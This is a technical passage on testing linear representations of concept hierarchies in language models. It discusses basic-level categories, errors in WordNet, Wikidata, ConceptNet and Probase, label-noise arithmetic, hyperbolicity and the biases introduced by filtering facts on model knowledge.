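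It is better to keep roles with clear members, such as "pet", and test them separately from the kinds. The overlap between "pet" and "mammal" is useful in membership tests. Roles that almost anything can play should be removed.

### What the results by level show

No published probing study appears to isolate the basic level. Park and colleagues plotted results for individual synsets without grouping the synsets by level of abstraction. Sakata and colleagues did plot accuracy by depth, but the members at their lowest level are often individuals, such as Babe Ruth, and the psychological findings about kinds of object don't directly apply to individuals. Most of the available evidence on differences between levels comes from asking models questions, so it concerns the information they can give and the names they use.

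The broadest study, *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?* (Sun, Xin and colleagues, 2024), tested 18 models with questions such as "Is Sinitic language a type of Sino-Tibetan language?" The questions came from ten taxonomies, ranging from eBay's product categories to biological classification. In the harder version, the wrong answers were siblings of the correct parent, so a model couldn't succeed by recognising the general topic. Guessing yes or no would be right half the time.

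Accuracy tended to fall from the root to the leaves in seven of the taxonomies. In the shopping taxonomies, most models stayed around 80% at every level. In the biological taxonomy, they did little better than guessing at the middle levels, then improved suddenly at the last step, from species to genus. Sun and colleagues attribute the jump to species names that contain the genus name, as *Verbascum chaixii* contains *Verbascum*. Accuracy also rose in a taxonomy of medical side effects, which has similar names near the leaves too.

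Part of the fall in accuracy towards the leaves may come from models declining to answer, since the study counted "I don't know" as a failure. On the language taxonomy, Claude 3 Opus answered only 24% of the hard questions correctly but declined to answer 71%. It was right on about 85% of those it did answer. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and later ones would probably get more of the rare facts right.

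The decline still matters for linear tests. If a model doesn't know that Hailu is a dialect of Hakka Chinese, no probe can recover the link, whether or not the model represents such links linearly. A quiz like Sakata and colleagues' avoids this problem, but it will usually remove more facts near the leaves, so the specific categories that remain are likely to be the famous ones.

Other results favour the basic level. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) gave models lists of specific Italian examples and asked for the category. The models chose the basic-level category, such as "fir", more accurately than the more general one, such as "plant". The paper suggests that models may have seen the examples more often beside the basic-level name. The design probably also raised accuracy at the basic level, because people had produced the examples in response to basic-level names.

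This is consistent with the decline that Sun and colleagues found. Their questions used more obscure child concepts at each lower level, while the Italian task kept the same examples and changed only the category above them.

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, came closest to repeating the original naming experiment. They showed two vision-language models 28,250 images from 565 basic-level categories and asked for a description "in minimal words". Llama 3.2 Vision used the basic-level name in 60% of its answers, and Molmo 7B-D in 52%.

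That is modest evidence of a preference. The students in 1976 used basic-level names almost every time, although the two tasks and sets of images differ. Sawyer and colleagues also counted every answer without the expected word as a choice of a more general or more specific level, even though some would have been synonyms or mistakes. A model that uses the word "dog" more often than "mammal" does not necessarily represent dogs more linearly than mammals.

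### A level that moves

Basic-level categories occur at different depths in WordNet, so a researcher can't select them by picking one depth. *Basic Level Categorization Facilitates Visual Object Recognition* (2015) found 308 of them at various heights in ImageNet, an image collection organised by WordNet synsets. The researchers settled some disagreements by hand. The categories also varied in size, from 891 images of hatchets to 147,873 of dogs.

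The level also depends on who does the naming. One of Rosch and colleagues' participants, a former airplane mechanic, listed many more attributes for particular types of plane than the other students did, and pictured planes from below, with their engines in view. Sawyer and colleagues cite Tanaka and Taylor (1991) for evidence that experts' most informative categories tend to lie below the usual basic level. When they prompted the models to answer as experts, the share of basic-level names fell from 60% to 54% for Llama and from 52% to 49% for Molmo. The expert prompt also made the models state a profession first, which used up part of a 30-token limit, so a few answers may have ended before the name.

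Culture has a similar effect. Anthropologists who studied how people classify local plants had placed the natural level at the genus, such as oak or maple, whereas the students Rosch and colleagues tested treated "tree" as basic. Rosch and colleagues suggest that the students didn't know enough about trees to use the finer divisions. They argue that people everywhere favour the categories that are easiest to tell apart, but that these categories differ between cultures.

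A language model is trained on text by both botanists and city-dwellers, who may name the same plant at different levels, so it may not have a single basic level. The safest method is to have people and the model name the same items from the hierarchy being tested. If both use "tree", the researcher can treat it as basic for that test, but if the model uses "oak", the human label is the wrong one to rely on.

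### Middle levels or the whole hierarchy

At the middle levels of a hierarchy, people agree on the members of each concept, the words are familiar, and a small sample is enough to estimate a vector. Because these conditions make a pass likely, failing a test confined to these levels would be serious evidence against linear representation, but passing it is only weak evidence in favour. A test on a single level also can't test hierarchy, because it leaves out the link between parent and child.

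A test that spans every level can check those links, but its average score is hard to interpret because it combines the result for "bird" with results that may be poor for other reasons. A poor result for "psychological feature" might come from WordNet, a noisy estimate or the model, and a poor result for a rare dialect might only mean that the model learned little about it.

For most purposes, the best range is the basic level plus the levels just above and below it, such as animal, bird and robin. For furniture and vehicles, the lower level has few one-word names, so a test on unembedding vectors can use those two categories with words like "chair" and "truck" as their members. The level just above the basic one deserves the most weight. People can agree on which members belong to its categories, but those members don't all look alike, so a pass is harder to explain by similarity. To take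 advantage of this, the researcher should hold out whole basic-level categories, for example by fitting the vehicle vector on cars and trucks and testing it on boats.

Nodes such as "entity" and "abstraction" can stay in the hierarchy when a distance test needs them to connect the branches, but their scores should not count toward the average. A study of abstract concepts has to include the upper levels. It would do better to start from a repaired top level than from WordNet's, and to show that its samples are large enough that a category whose members have so little in common could pass.

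## Curated taxonomies and noisier relation graphs

WordNet is small enough for people to have checked much of it by hand. Covering athletes, companies or recent inventions requires a larger source, and the larger sources contain more mistakes. A wrong link in a hierarchy does more damage than a wrong entry in a plain list, because everything below the link gets a wrong ancestor.

The table compares two hand-built taxonomies with three broad relation graphs. The WordNet counts come from *On the Transitivity of Hypernym-Hyponym Relations in Data-Driven Lexical Taxonomies* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), and the Wikidata counts come from *YAGO 4.5* (Suchanek, Alam and colleagues, 2023).

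| Collection | Who made the links | Size | Kinds of link |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet 3.0 nouns | Lexicographers at Princeton | 82,115 synsets, 84,428 upward links | Mainly "kind of" |
| United Nations regions | UN statisticians | 5 continents, 22 regions, about 250 countries and territories | "Part of" |
| Wikidata | Volunteers and automated programs | Over 100 million entities, about 2.8 million of them classes | More than 10,000 |
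| ConceptNet 5.5 | Volunteers, dictionaries and other databases | About 8 million words and phrases, 21 million links | 36 |
| Probase | Programs that scan web pages | 2.65 million concepts, 20.76 million links | "Is a" |

### Faults in the hand-built taxonomies

Early versions of WordNet used the same link for "a heroine is a woman" and "Rosa Parks is a woman", although "heroine" names a class of people and "Rosa Parks" names one person. Miller and Hristea (2006) separated the two kinds of link in *WordNet Nouns*. They couldn't automate this because many capitalised nouns, such as "Tylenol", name classes. So they read through 24,073 synsets and tagged 7,671 as instances, about 9% of WordNet's nouns.

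Some cases required judgement. Hristea counted the Bible as an instance, like other sacred texts, while Miller counted it as a class because WordNet lists versions of it, such as the King James. They agreed to label it a class. They also labelled every language a class because they considered only acts of speech to be instances.

Without the tags, "composer" may seem to have many subcategories, when most of its children are individual people. An individual has no members from which to estimate a category vector, so a parent-child test on Beethoven and "composer" compares one name's vector with an average over many names. Since version 2.1, researchers have been able to use the tags to leave such links out.

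The UN regions have few errors, but they are conventions drawn up for statistics. They place Cyprus in Western Asia, although it is a member of the European Union. A test based on them would mark a model wrong for grouping Cyprus with Greece, as many people do.

### Faults in Wikidata

Anyone can edit Wikidata, and its software accepts edits that contradict the rest of the database. Two relations form its hierarchy, "subclass of", which links a class to a broader one (physicist to scientist), and "instance of", which links an individual to a class (Einstein to physicist).

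Subclass links can be chained. If physicists are scientists and scientists are people, then physicists are people. Instance links can't be chained this way. In Wikidata, "scientist" is a subclass of "person" and also an instance of "profession". Both statements are reasonable, but a researcher who merges the two relations into a single "is a" link will conclude that Einstein is a profession.

Many Wikidata entries are less defensible. *Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (Patel-Schneider and Doğan, 2024) cites two earlier counts of items that are both an instance and a subclass of the same class. Brasileiro and colleagues found 15,177 in 2016, and Dadalto and colleagues found more than two million in 2021, most of them in biology. Patel-Schneider and Doğan also found 120 items that were instances of themselves, including several people, and judged 113 of the 120 to be errors.

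The number of classes in Wikidata depends on how a class is defined. Patel-Schneider and Doğan counted 115,360 classes if a class must have an instance, and 19.3 million if it can meet any of three common definitions. A study that reports results "on Wikidata classes" therefore has to give its definition.

Zhao and Takeda (2025), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy*, sampled entities from six domains and found structural errors in at least 40% of them, rising to 80% or more in genetics and geography. These errors are not necessarily false labels, because their rule counts any entity that is both an instance and a subclass as an error. It would also reject "English", which is an instance of a natural language and has subclasses such as American English.

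Suchanek and colleagues counted other faults, which affect the linear tests in different ways:

| Fault | How common | Effect on a linear test |
|---|---|---|
| Loops, such as method and technique, each a subclass of the other | 62 | The two classes must have the same members, so child minus parent is zero and depth is undefined |
| Links that skip a level already covered by other links | 377,000 | Membership doesn't change, but path lengths shrink |
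| Several routes to the root | 44 per instance on average | No single depth or path to test |
| Classes without instances | 2.6 million | Nothing to estimate a vector from |

Wikidata also has near-duplicate concepts, such as "geographic region", "geographical area" and "physical location". A test that accepts only one parent as correct would score a model's choice among them almost at random.

### Faults in ConceptNet and Probase

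ConceptNet began as a collection of everyday facts entered by volunteers, and it now also draws on dictionaries and WordNet. Most of its nodes are words rather than senses, so a single "bat" node can have links for both the animal and the club. Its relations include "used for" and "at location" as well as "is a". If a researcher ignores these relation labels, "dog" can be one step from "kennel", and path length no longer measures position in a hierarchy. Keeping only the "is a" links avoids this problem, but the words remain ambiguous.

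Probase is built from phrases like "famous basketball players such as Michael Jordan", which a program treats as evidence that Michael Jordan is a famous basketball player. The phrases don't mark which sense of a word is meant, so the links "pasta is a dish" and "a dish is a utensil" wrongly imply that pasta is a utensil. Probase also has the car seat problem, where people accept each link but reject the conclusion.

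Missing links are at least as common as wrong ones. Liang and colleagues found more than 4.5 billion pairs of terms, a and c, that Probase links through an intermediate term b but not directly. In a sample of 5,000 such chains that were valid according to WordNet, an average of only 13% of the terms under b had a direct link to c, although nearly all of them should belong under c. For invalid chains, the average was 1.5%. An absent link in Probase is therefore poor evidence that a word isn't a member of a category.

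Members missing from a relation graph can make a good probe look bad. Suppose a category has 1,000 true members and the graph lists 700 of them. A perfect probe accepts all 1,000, but a researcher who treats the 300 unlisted members as non-members will measure a precision of 70%.

### How errors spread along a path

Researchers usually find a category's members by following links upward, so each label depends on every link in the path. If each link has a 95% chance of being correct and errors are independent, the chance that all links in a five-step path are correct is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

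| Accuracy of each link | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 48% |

In WordNet, dog is seven steps below animal. Errors can accumulate over that many links, so an error rate that seems tolerable for a test of parents and children can ruin a test of distant ancestors.

The formula slightly underestimates how often ancestor labels are correct, because a wrong link can still lead to the right ancestor. Filing whales under fish, for example, still gives them the correct label "animal". The assumption of independence is a more serious weakness. *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of "city", which Wikidata places under "spatial entity", then "geometric object", then "mathematical object". Each step sounds plausible, but together they make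 every kind of city a mathematical object.

Patel-Schneider and Doğan found similar concentrations. Wikidata contained 591 direct instances of individual humans. For example, "Bennifer", the nickname of a celebrity couple, was listed as an instance of Jennifer Lopez. One wrong statement about an entry called "Ogham Person Concept" caused 538 of them. Another link, in chemistry, had more than three million descendants.

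Concentrated errors are easier to repair. After the two researchers broke the 113 faulty loops and made related corrections, the number of classes at the top of implausibly long chains of instances fell from 1,413 to 722. But when they removed the chemistry link, the number of conflicts it had seemed to cause rose slightly, because the same classes had other conflicting links.

Checking a sample of links is a poor way to estimate the quality of ancestor labels. If a researcher checks 200 links and finds ten wrong, the link accuracy is 95%, give or take three points. If errors are independent, the accuracy of labels five links up could then be anywhere from 66% to 90%. A better method is to sample the ancestor labels themselves, checking whether "dog" is an animal and not just whether it is a canine, which also captures the effect of clustered errors.

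### Random and systematic label errors

Suppose a probe is right about 95% of words, and someone flips 10% of the test labels at random. The probe agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its apparent accuracy is

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

If the flip rate f is known, the calculation can be reversed:

true accuracy = (apparent accuracy − f) / (1 − 2f).

With f = 0.1, an apparent 86% becomes (0.86 − 0.10)/0.80, or 95% again. Random errors also shrink the gap between two probes by a fifth, but they don't change which one is better on average.

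Random errors in the training labels barely change the estimated direction when there is plenty of data. If there are equal numbers of members and non-members and 10% of each are mislabeled, the difference between the two group means shrinks by 20% but keeps its direction. However, when there are fewer words than dimensions, a probe can fit the wrong labels exactly.

Flipping every label at the same rate is unrealistic for a rare category. In a vocabulary of 60,000 words with 600 mammals, a 10% flip rate would add 5,940 false mammals and leave 540 real ones. Researchers therefore need separate estimates of how many listed members are wrong and how many real members the list leaves out.

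A probe can learn a taxonomy's systematic errors because they follow a pattern. Suppose a model places birds at (1, 0), bats at (0, 1) and all other animals at (0, 0), and a taxonomy wrongly lists every bat as a bird. If bats are 10% of the test words, the true bird direction (1, 0) matches 90% of the labels. The direction (1, 1) matches all of them because it gives birds and bats the same score. A probe trained on these labels will learn (1, 1) and score 100%, even though it classifies every bat as a bird.

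Random errors make a good probe look worse than it is, but this consistent mislabeling makes a worse probe look perfect. Testing on held-out words doesn't expose the problem, because the held-out bats have the same wrong label. Shuffling the vectors doesn't expose it either, because that also destroys the pattern the probe learned, so the probe still performs far better on the real vectors. The same could happen with a "profession" category that contained every scientist in Wikidata. The probe might find a direction for people with jobs, and the researcher would report it as a direction for professions.

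To find the error, the researcher has to check some of the words on which the probe and the labels agree, or compare the labels with a second source that is unlikely to share the error. Checking the words on which the probe and the labels disagree won't help either, as there may be none.

### Clean and small, or noisy and broad

The main advantage of a curated tree is that failures are easier to interpret. If a probe can't separate WordNet's birds from its fish, bad labels are unlikely to be the cause. A failure on Wikidata might come from the model, or from a loop, a missing link or a confusion between classes and instances in the graph. Curated trees also have known path lengths and a stable published version, so other researchers can repeat the test exactly.

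A curated taxonomy has few entities, though, and its divisions reflect its editors' theory of the subject. WordNet's maintenance ended in 2012, according to Suchanek and colleagues, so it lacks many newer concepts. Its files have also been on the web for decades and are probably in the training text of most language models. A model trained on WordNet might reproduce its chains of categories without having learned them from ordinary writing. Those chains would still show how the model stores a hierarchy, but they would be weaker evidence that hierarchies in general take that form.

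This last objection applies to relation graphs too, because training text includes Wikipedia and probably much of Wikidata. A better check is to write new categories that people agree on but that no published taxonomy contains, then compare the results with those for WordNet categories of similar size.

The strongest argument for noisy graphs is that they show whether a result holds outside a curated sample. A finding about a few hundred WordNet synsets may depend on common, single-word nouns with clear boundaries. Wikidata adds companies and athletes, and its several kinds of link let researchers test whether "part of" and "subclass of" behave alike. A lower score is expected and needn't count against the hypothesis. If an audit finds random errors in 10% of the labels, 86% accuracy on the noisy graph is consistent with 95% on clean labels, but 70% accuracy is not.

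The curated tree is the better choice for first testing whether a hierarchy has linear structure, and the noisy graph is more useful afterwards for testing how far the finding extends.

### Extracting a clean part

Researchers can also cut a cleaner hierarchy out of a large graph. YAGO 4.5 is the most fully documented example. Suchanek and colleagues discarded Wikidata's upper levels and replaced them with a small set of classes based on Schema.org, a vocabulary that search companies developed for labelling web pages. They then attached Wikidata's lower classes and removed

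- 57 loops
- 40,000 redundant links
- 9,000 links that would have put a class under two top-level classes that can't share members
- 1.3 million classes without instances.

The result has 133,000 classes and 49 million entities, with no loops and an average of two to three paths to the root. The rule about incompatible top-level classes is particularly useful for membership tests because it catches classes misplaced in an unrelated branch. But these checks only find contradictions, so they miss false links that don't cause one.

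Cleaning a graph by its loops alone has the same limit. *Graph-Based Wrong IsA Relation Detection in a Large-Scale Lexical Taxonomy* (Liang and colleagues, 2017) used loops in Probase to detect wrong links with 91% accuracy and removed 74,000, well under 1% of the total. The false step from Einstein to profession doesn't close a loop, so this method can't detect it.

YAGO still has multiple inheritance, so a researcher who needs a strict tree must either choose one parent for each class, as Nava and Wyart did with WordNet, or keep only the classes that already have one parent. The two methods give very different results. Zhao and Takeda used the second as a benchmark for an ideal Wikidata, keeping classes with exactly one "subclass of" link, no "instance of" link and at least one instance. Of 4.9 million classes, 43,065 remained, in about 24,000 separate trees. The trees average fewer than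 two classes each, which leaves almost no hierarchy to test.

*Comparing Constraints for Taxonomic Organization* reports that most researchers working with automatically extracted links choose the tree with the greatest total weight, where a link's weight reflects the evidence for it. This keeps more of the graph but favours links that people often state explicitly.

Keeping only the links that two sources share can remove many errors that no structural rule would detect. Suppose 90% of the links in one graph are right, and a second, independent graph contains 60% of the right links and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of every 100 links in the first graph, 54 right and 0.5 wrong ones remain, so 99% of the remainder is right. This discards nearly half the links, and those that remain will mostly concern well-known things. The calculation fails if one source is derived from the other. ConceptNet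 includes WordNet, and YAGO 4.5 comes from Wikidata, so agreement within either pair is weak evidence that a link is right.

Using a language model to clean a hierarchy is risky if the hierarchy will then be used to test language models. *Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models* uses such models to help decide which links to keep. Zhao and Takeda use a neural network to compare the text descriptions of an entity and its parents, and flag pairs whose vectors are far apart. Both methods make sense for repairing a database, but they would remove links that don't fit what language models have learned, so a model's success on the remaining links would be less surprising.

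Sakata and colleagues partly face this problem. They avoided taking categories for people and organizations from Wikidata because some of its category names exist only for classification. Instead, they had GPT-5 propose entities and kept those with a Wikidata entry. A Wikidata entry confirms that a company exists, but not that GPT-5 put it in the right industry.

### Measuring how tree-like a graph is

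After cleaning, a researcher may want a number for how close the graph is to a tree. Gromov hyperbolicity provides one. Take any four nodes a, b, c and d, and add up their distances in three ways:

- d(a, b) + d(c, d)
- d(a, c) + d(b, d)
- d(a, d) + d(b, c)

The value δ for those four nodes is half the difference between the two largest sums. The hyperbolicity of the graph is the largest δ over all sets of four nodes.

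In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, so δ is 0. For example, suppose dog and cat are children of mammal, owl and robin are children of bird, and mammal and bird are children of animal. Pairing dog with cat and owl with robin gives 2 + 2 = 4, while each of the other pairings gives 4 + 4 = 8. The result is (8 − 8)/2 = 0.

Now let dog and cat both have the parents mammal and pet, which are themselves children of animal. For the nodes mammal, pet, dog and cat, the sums are

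- mammal to pet plus dog to cat: 2 + 2 = 4
- mammal to dog plus pet to cat: 1 + 1 = 2
- mammal to cat plus pet to dog: 1 + 1 = 2

so δ = (4 − 2)/2 = 1. No set of four nodes in this graph gives more, so its hyperbolicity is 1.

A single loop of four links is enough to produce that value, so the maximum δ can be the same whether a graph has one such loop or thousands. The average δ is more informative. In the five-node example, three of the five sets of four nodes have a δ of 1 and the other two have a δ of 0, so the average is 0.6. WordNet's nouns have about 2 × 10¹⁸ sets of four, so researchers have to average over a random sample. Comparing δ with the typical distance between nodes also helps, because a δ of 1 matters much more when nodes are two steps apart than when they are 15 apart.

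Hyperbolicity (δ) misses some flaws in a concept graph. An extra link from dog to animal that skips only mammal creates a triangle, but δ stays at 0. A tree also has a δ of 0, even if it is full of false links. Nor can δ be used to tell whether a distance test can succeed. If dog has two parents that share a single parent, δ is 1, yet the squared distances between vectors can match the graph distances exactly. Adding cat under the same two parents makes an exact match impossible but leaves δ at 1. Hyperbolicity is best for comparing a graph before and after cleaning.

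### Keeping only what the model knows

The last way to filter a hierarchy is to quiz the model on it, as Sakata and colleagues did by offering five possible parents for each item. This keeps gaps in the model's knowledge from counting as failures of the probe, but it also changes the hierarchy and the meaning of the result.

Filtering kept 90% of the cities for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 64% of the countries and 44% of the research topics. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, it kept 29% of the topics. For the larger model, filtering also cut the number of possible parents for a topic from 219 to 140, which makes the probe more likely to pick the right parent by chance. Filtering separately for each model therefore produces different tests.

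Filtering out the facts a model answers incorrectly can also bias the sample toward linearly stored facts. Suppose a model stores half of its facts linearly and answers 90% of those correctly, but only 45% of the others. Two thirds of the correctly answered facts are then linear, so a perfect probe would give a figure of 67%. That is right for the facts the model can state but too high for the domain as a whole. There is no direct evidence that linear facts are easier to state, but a study that tests only correctly answered facts can't rule it out.

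Lucky guesses push the score the other way. If a model picks one of the five options at random when it doesn't know the answer, then getting 44% right means it knew about 30% and guessed the other 14%. Nearly a third of the surviving research topics would then be guesses, compared with about 3% of the cities. A probe could place the guessed topics correctly only by chance, so its accuracy at that level could hardly exceed 70% even if the model stored every fact it knew linearly. This may partly explain why research topics had the lowest accuracy of the five domains. Real guesses aren't random, so these figures are rough. Asking each question twice with different wrong options would cut the share of guesses from about 32% to 9%, if the two guesses were independent.

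To compare models fairly, Sakata and colleagues also ran the test on only the facts that all four models had answered correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy hardly changed in any domain. The success rate of edits to the hidden states changed little in four domains but fell from 0.35 to 0.12 for research topics. The model and method were the same, so the choice of facts appears to have caused this drop. A shared set also has its own bias, because the weakest model excludes the most facts.

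The filter used the same prompt format as the main experiments, so it favoured facts that this format brings out. Filtering with a different format would make the selection less dependent on the test. The researcher should also run the probe on the rejected links and plot its accuracy against the probability that the model gave to the correct parent. If accuracy rises steadily with that probability, gaps in what the model learned probably explain many of the failures. Such gaps can't explain failures on links where the model gave the correct parent a high probability.
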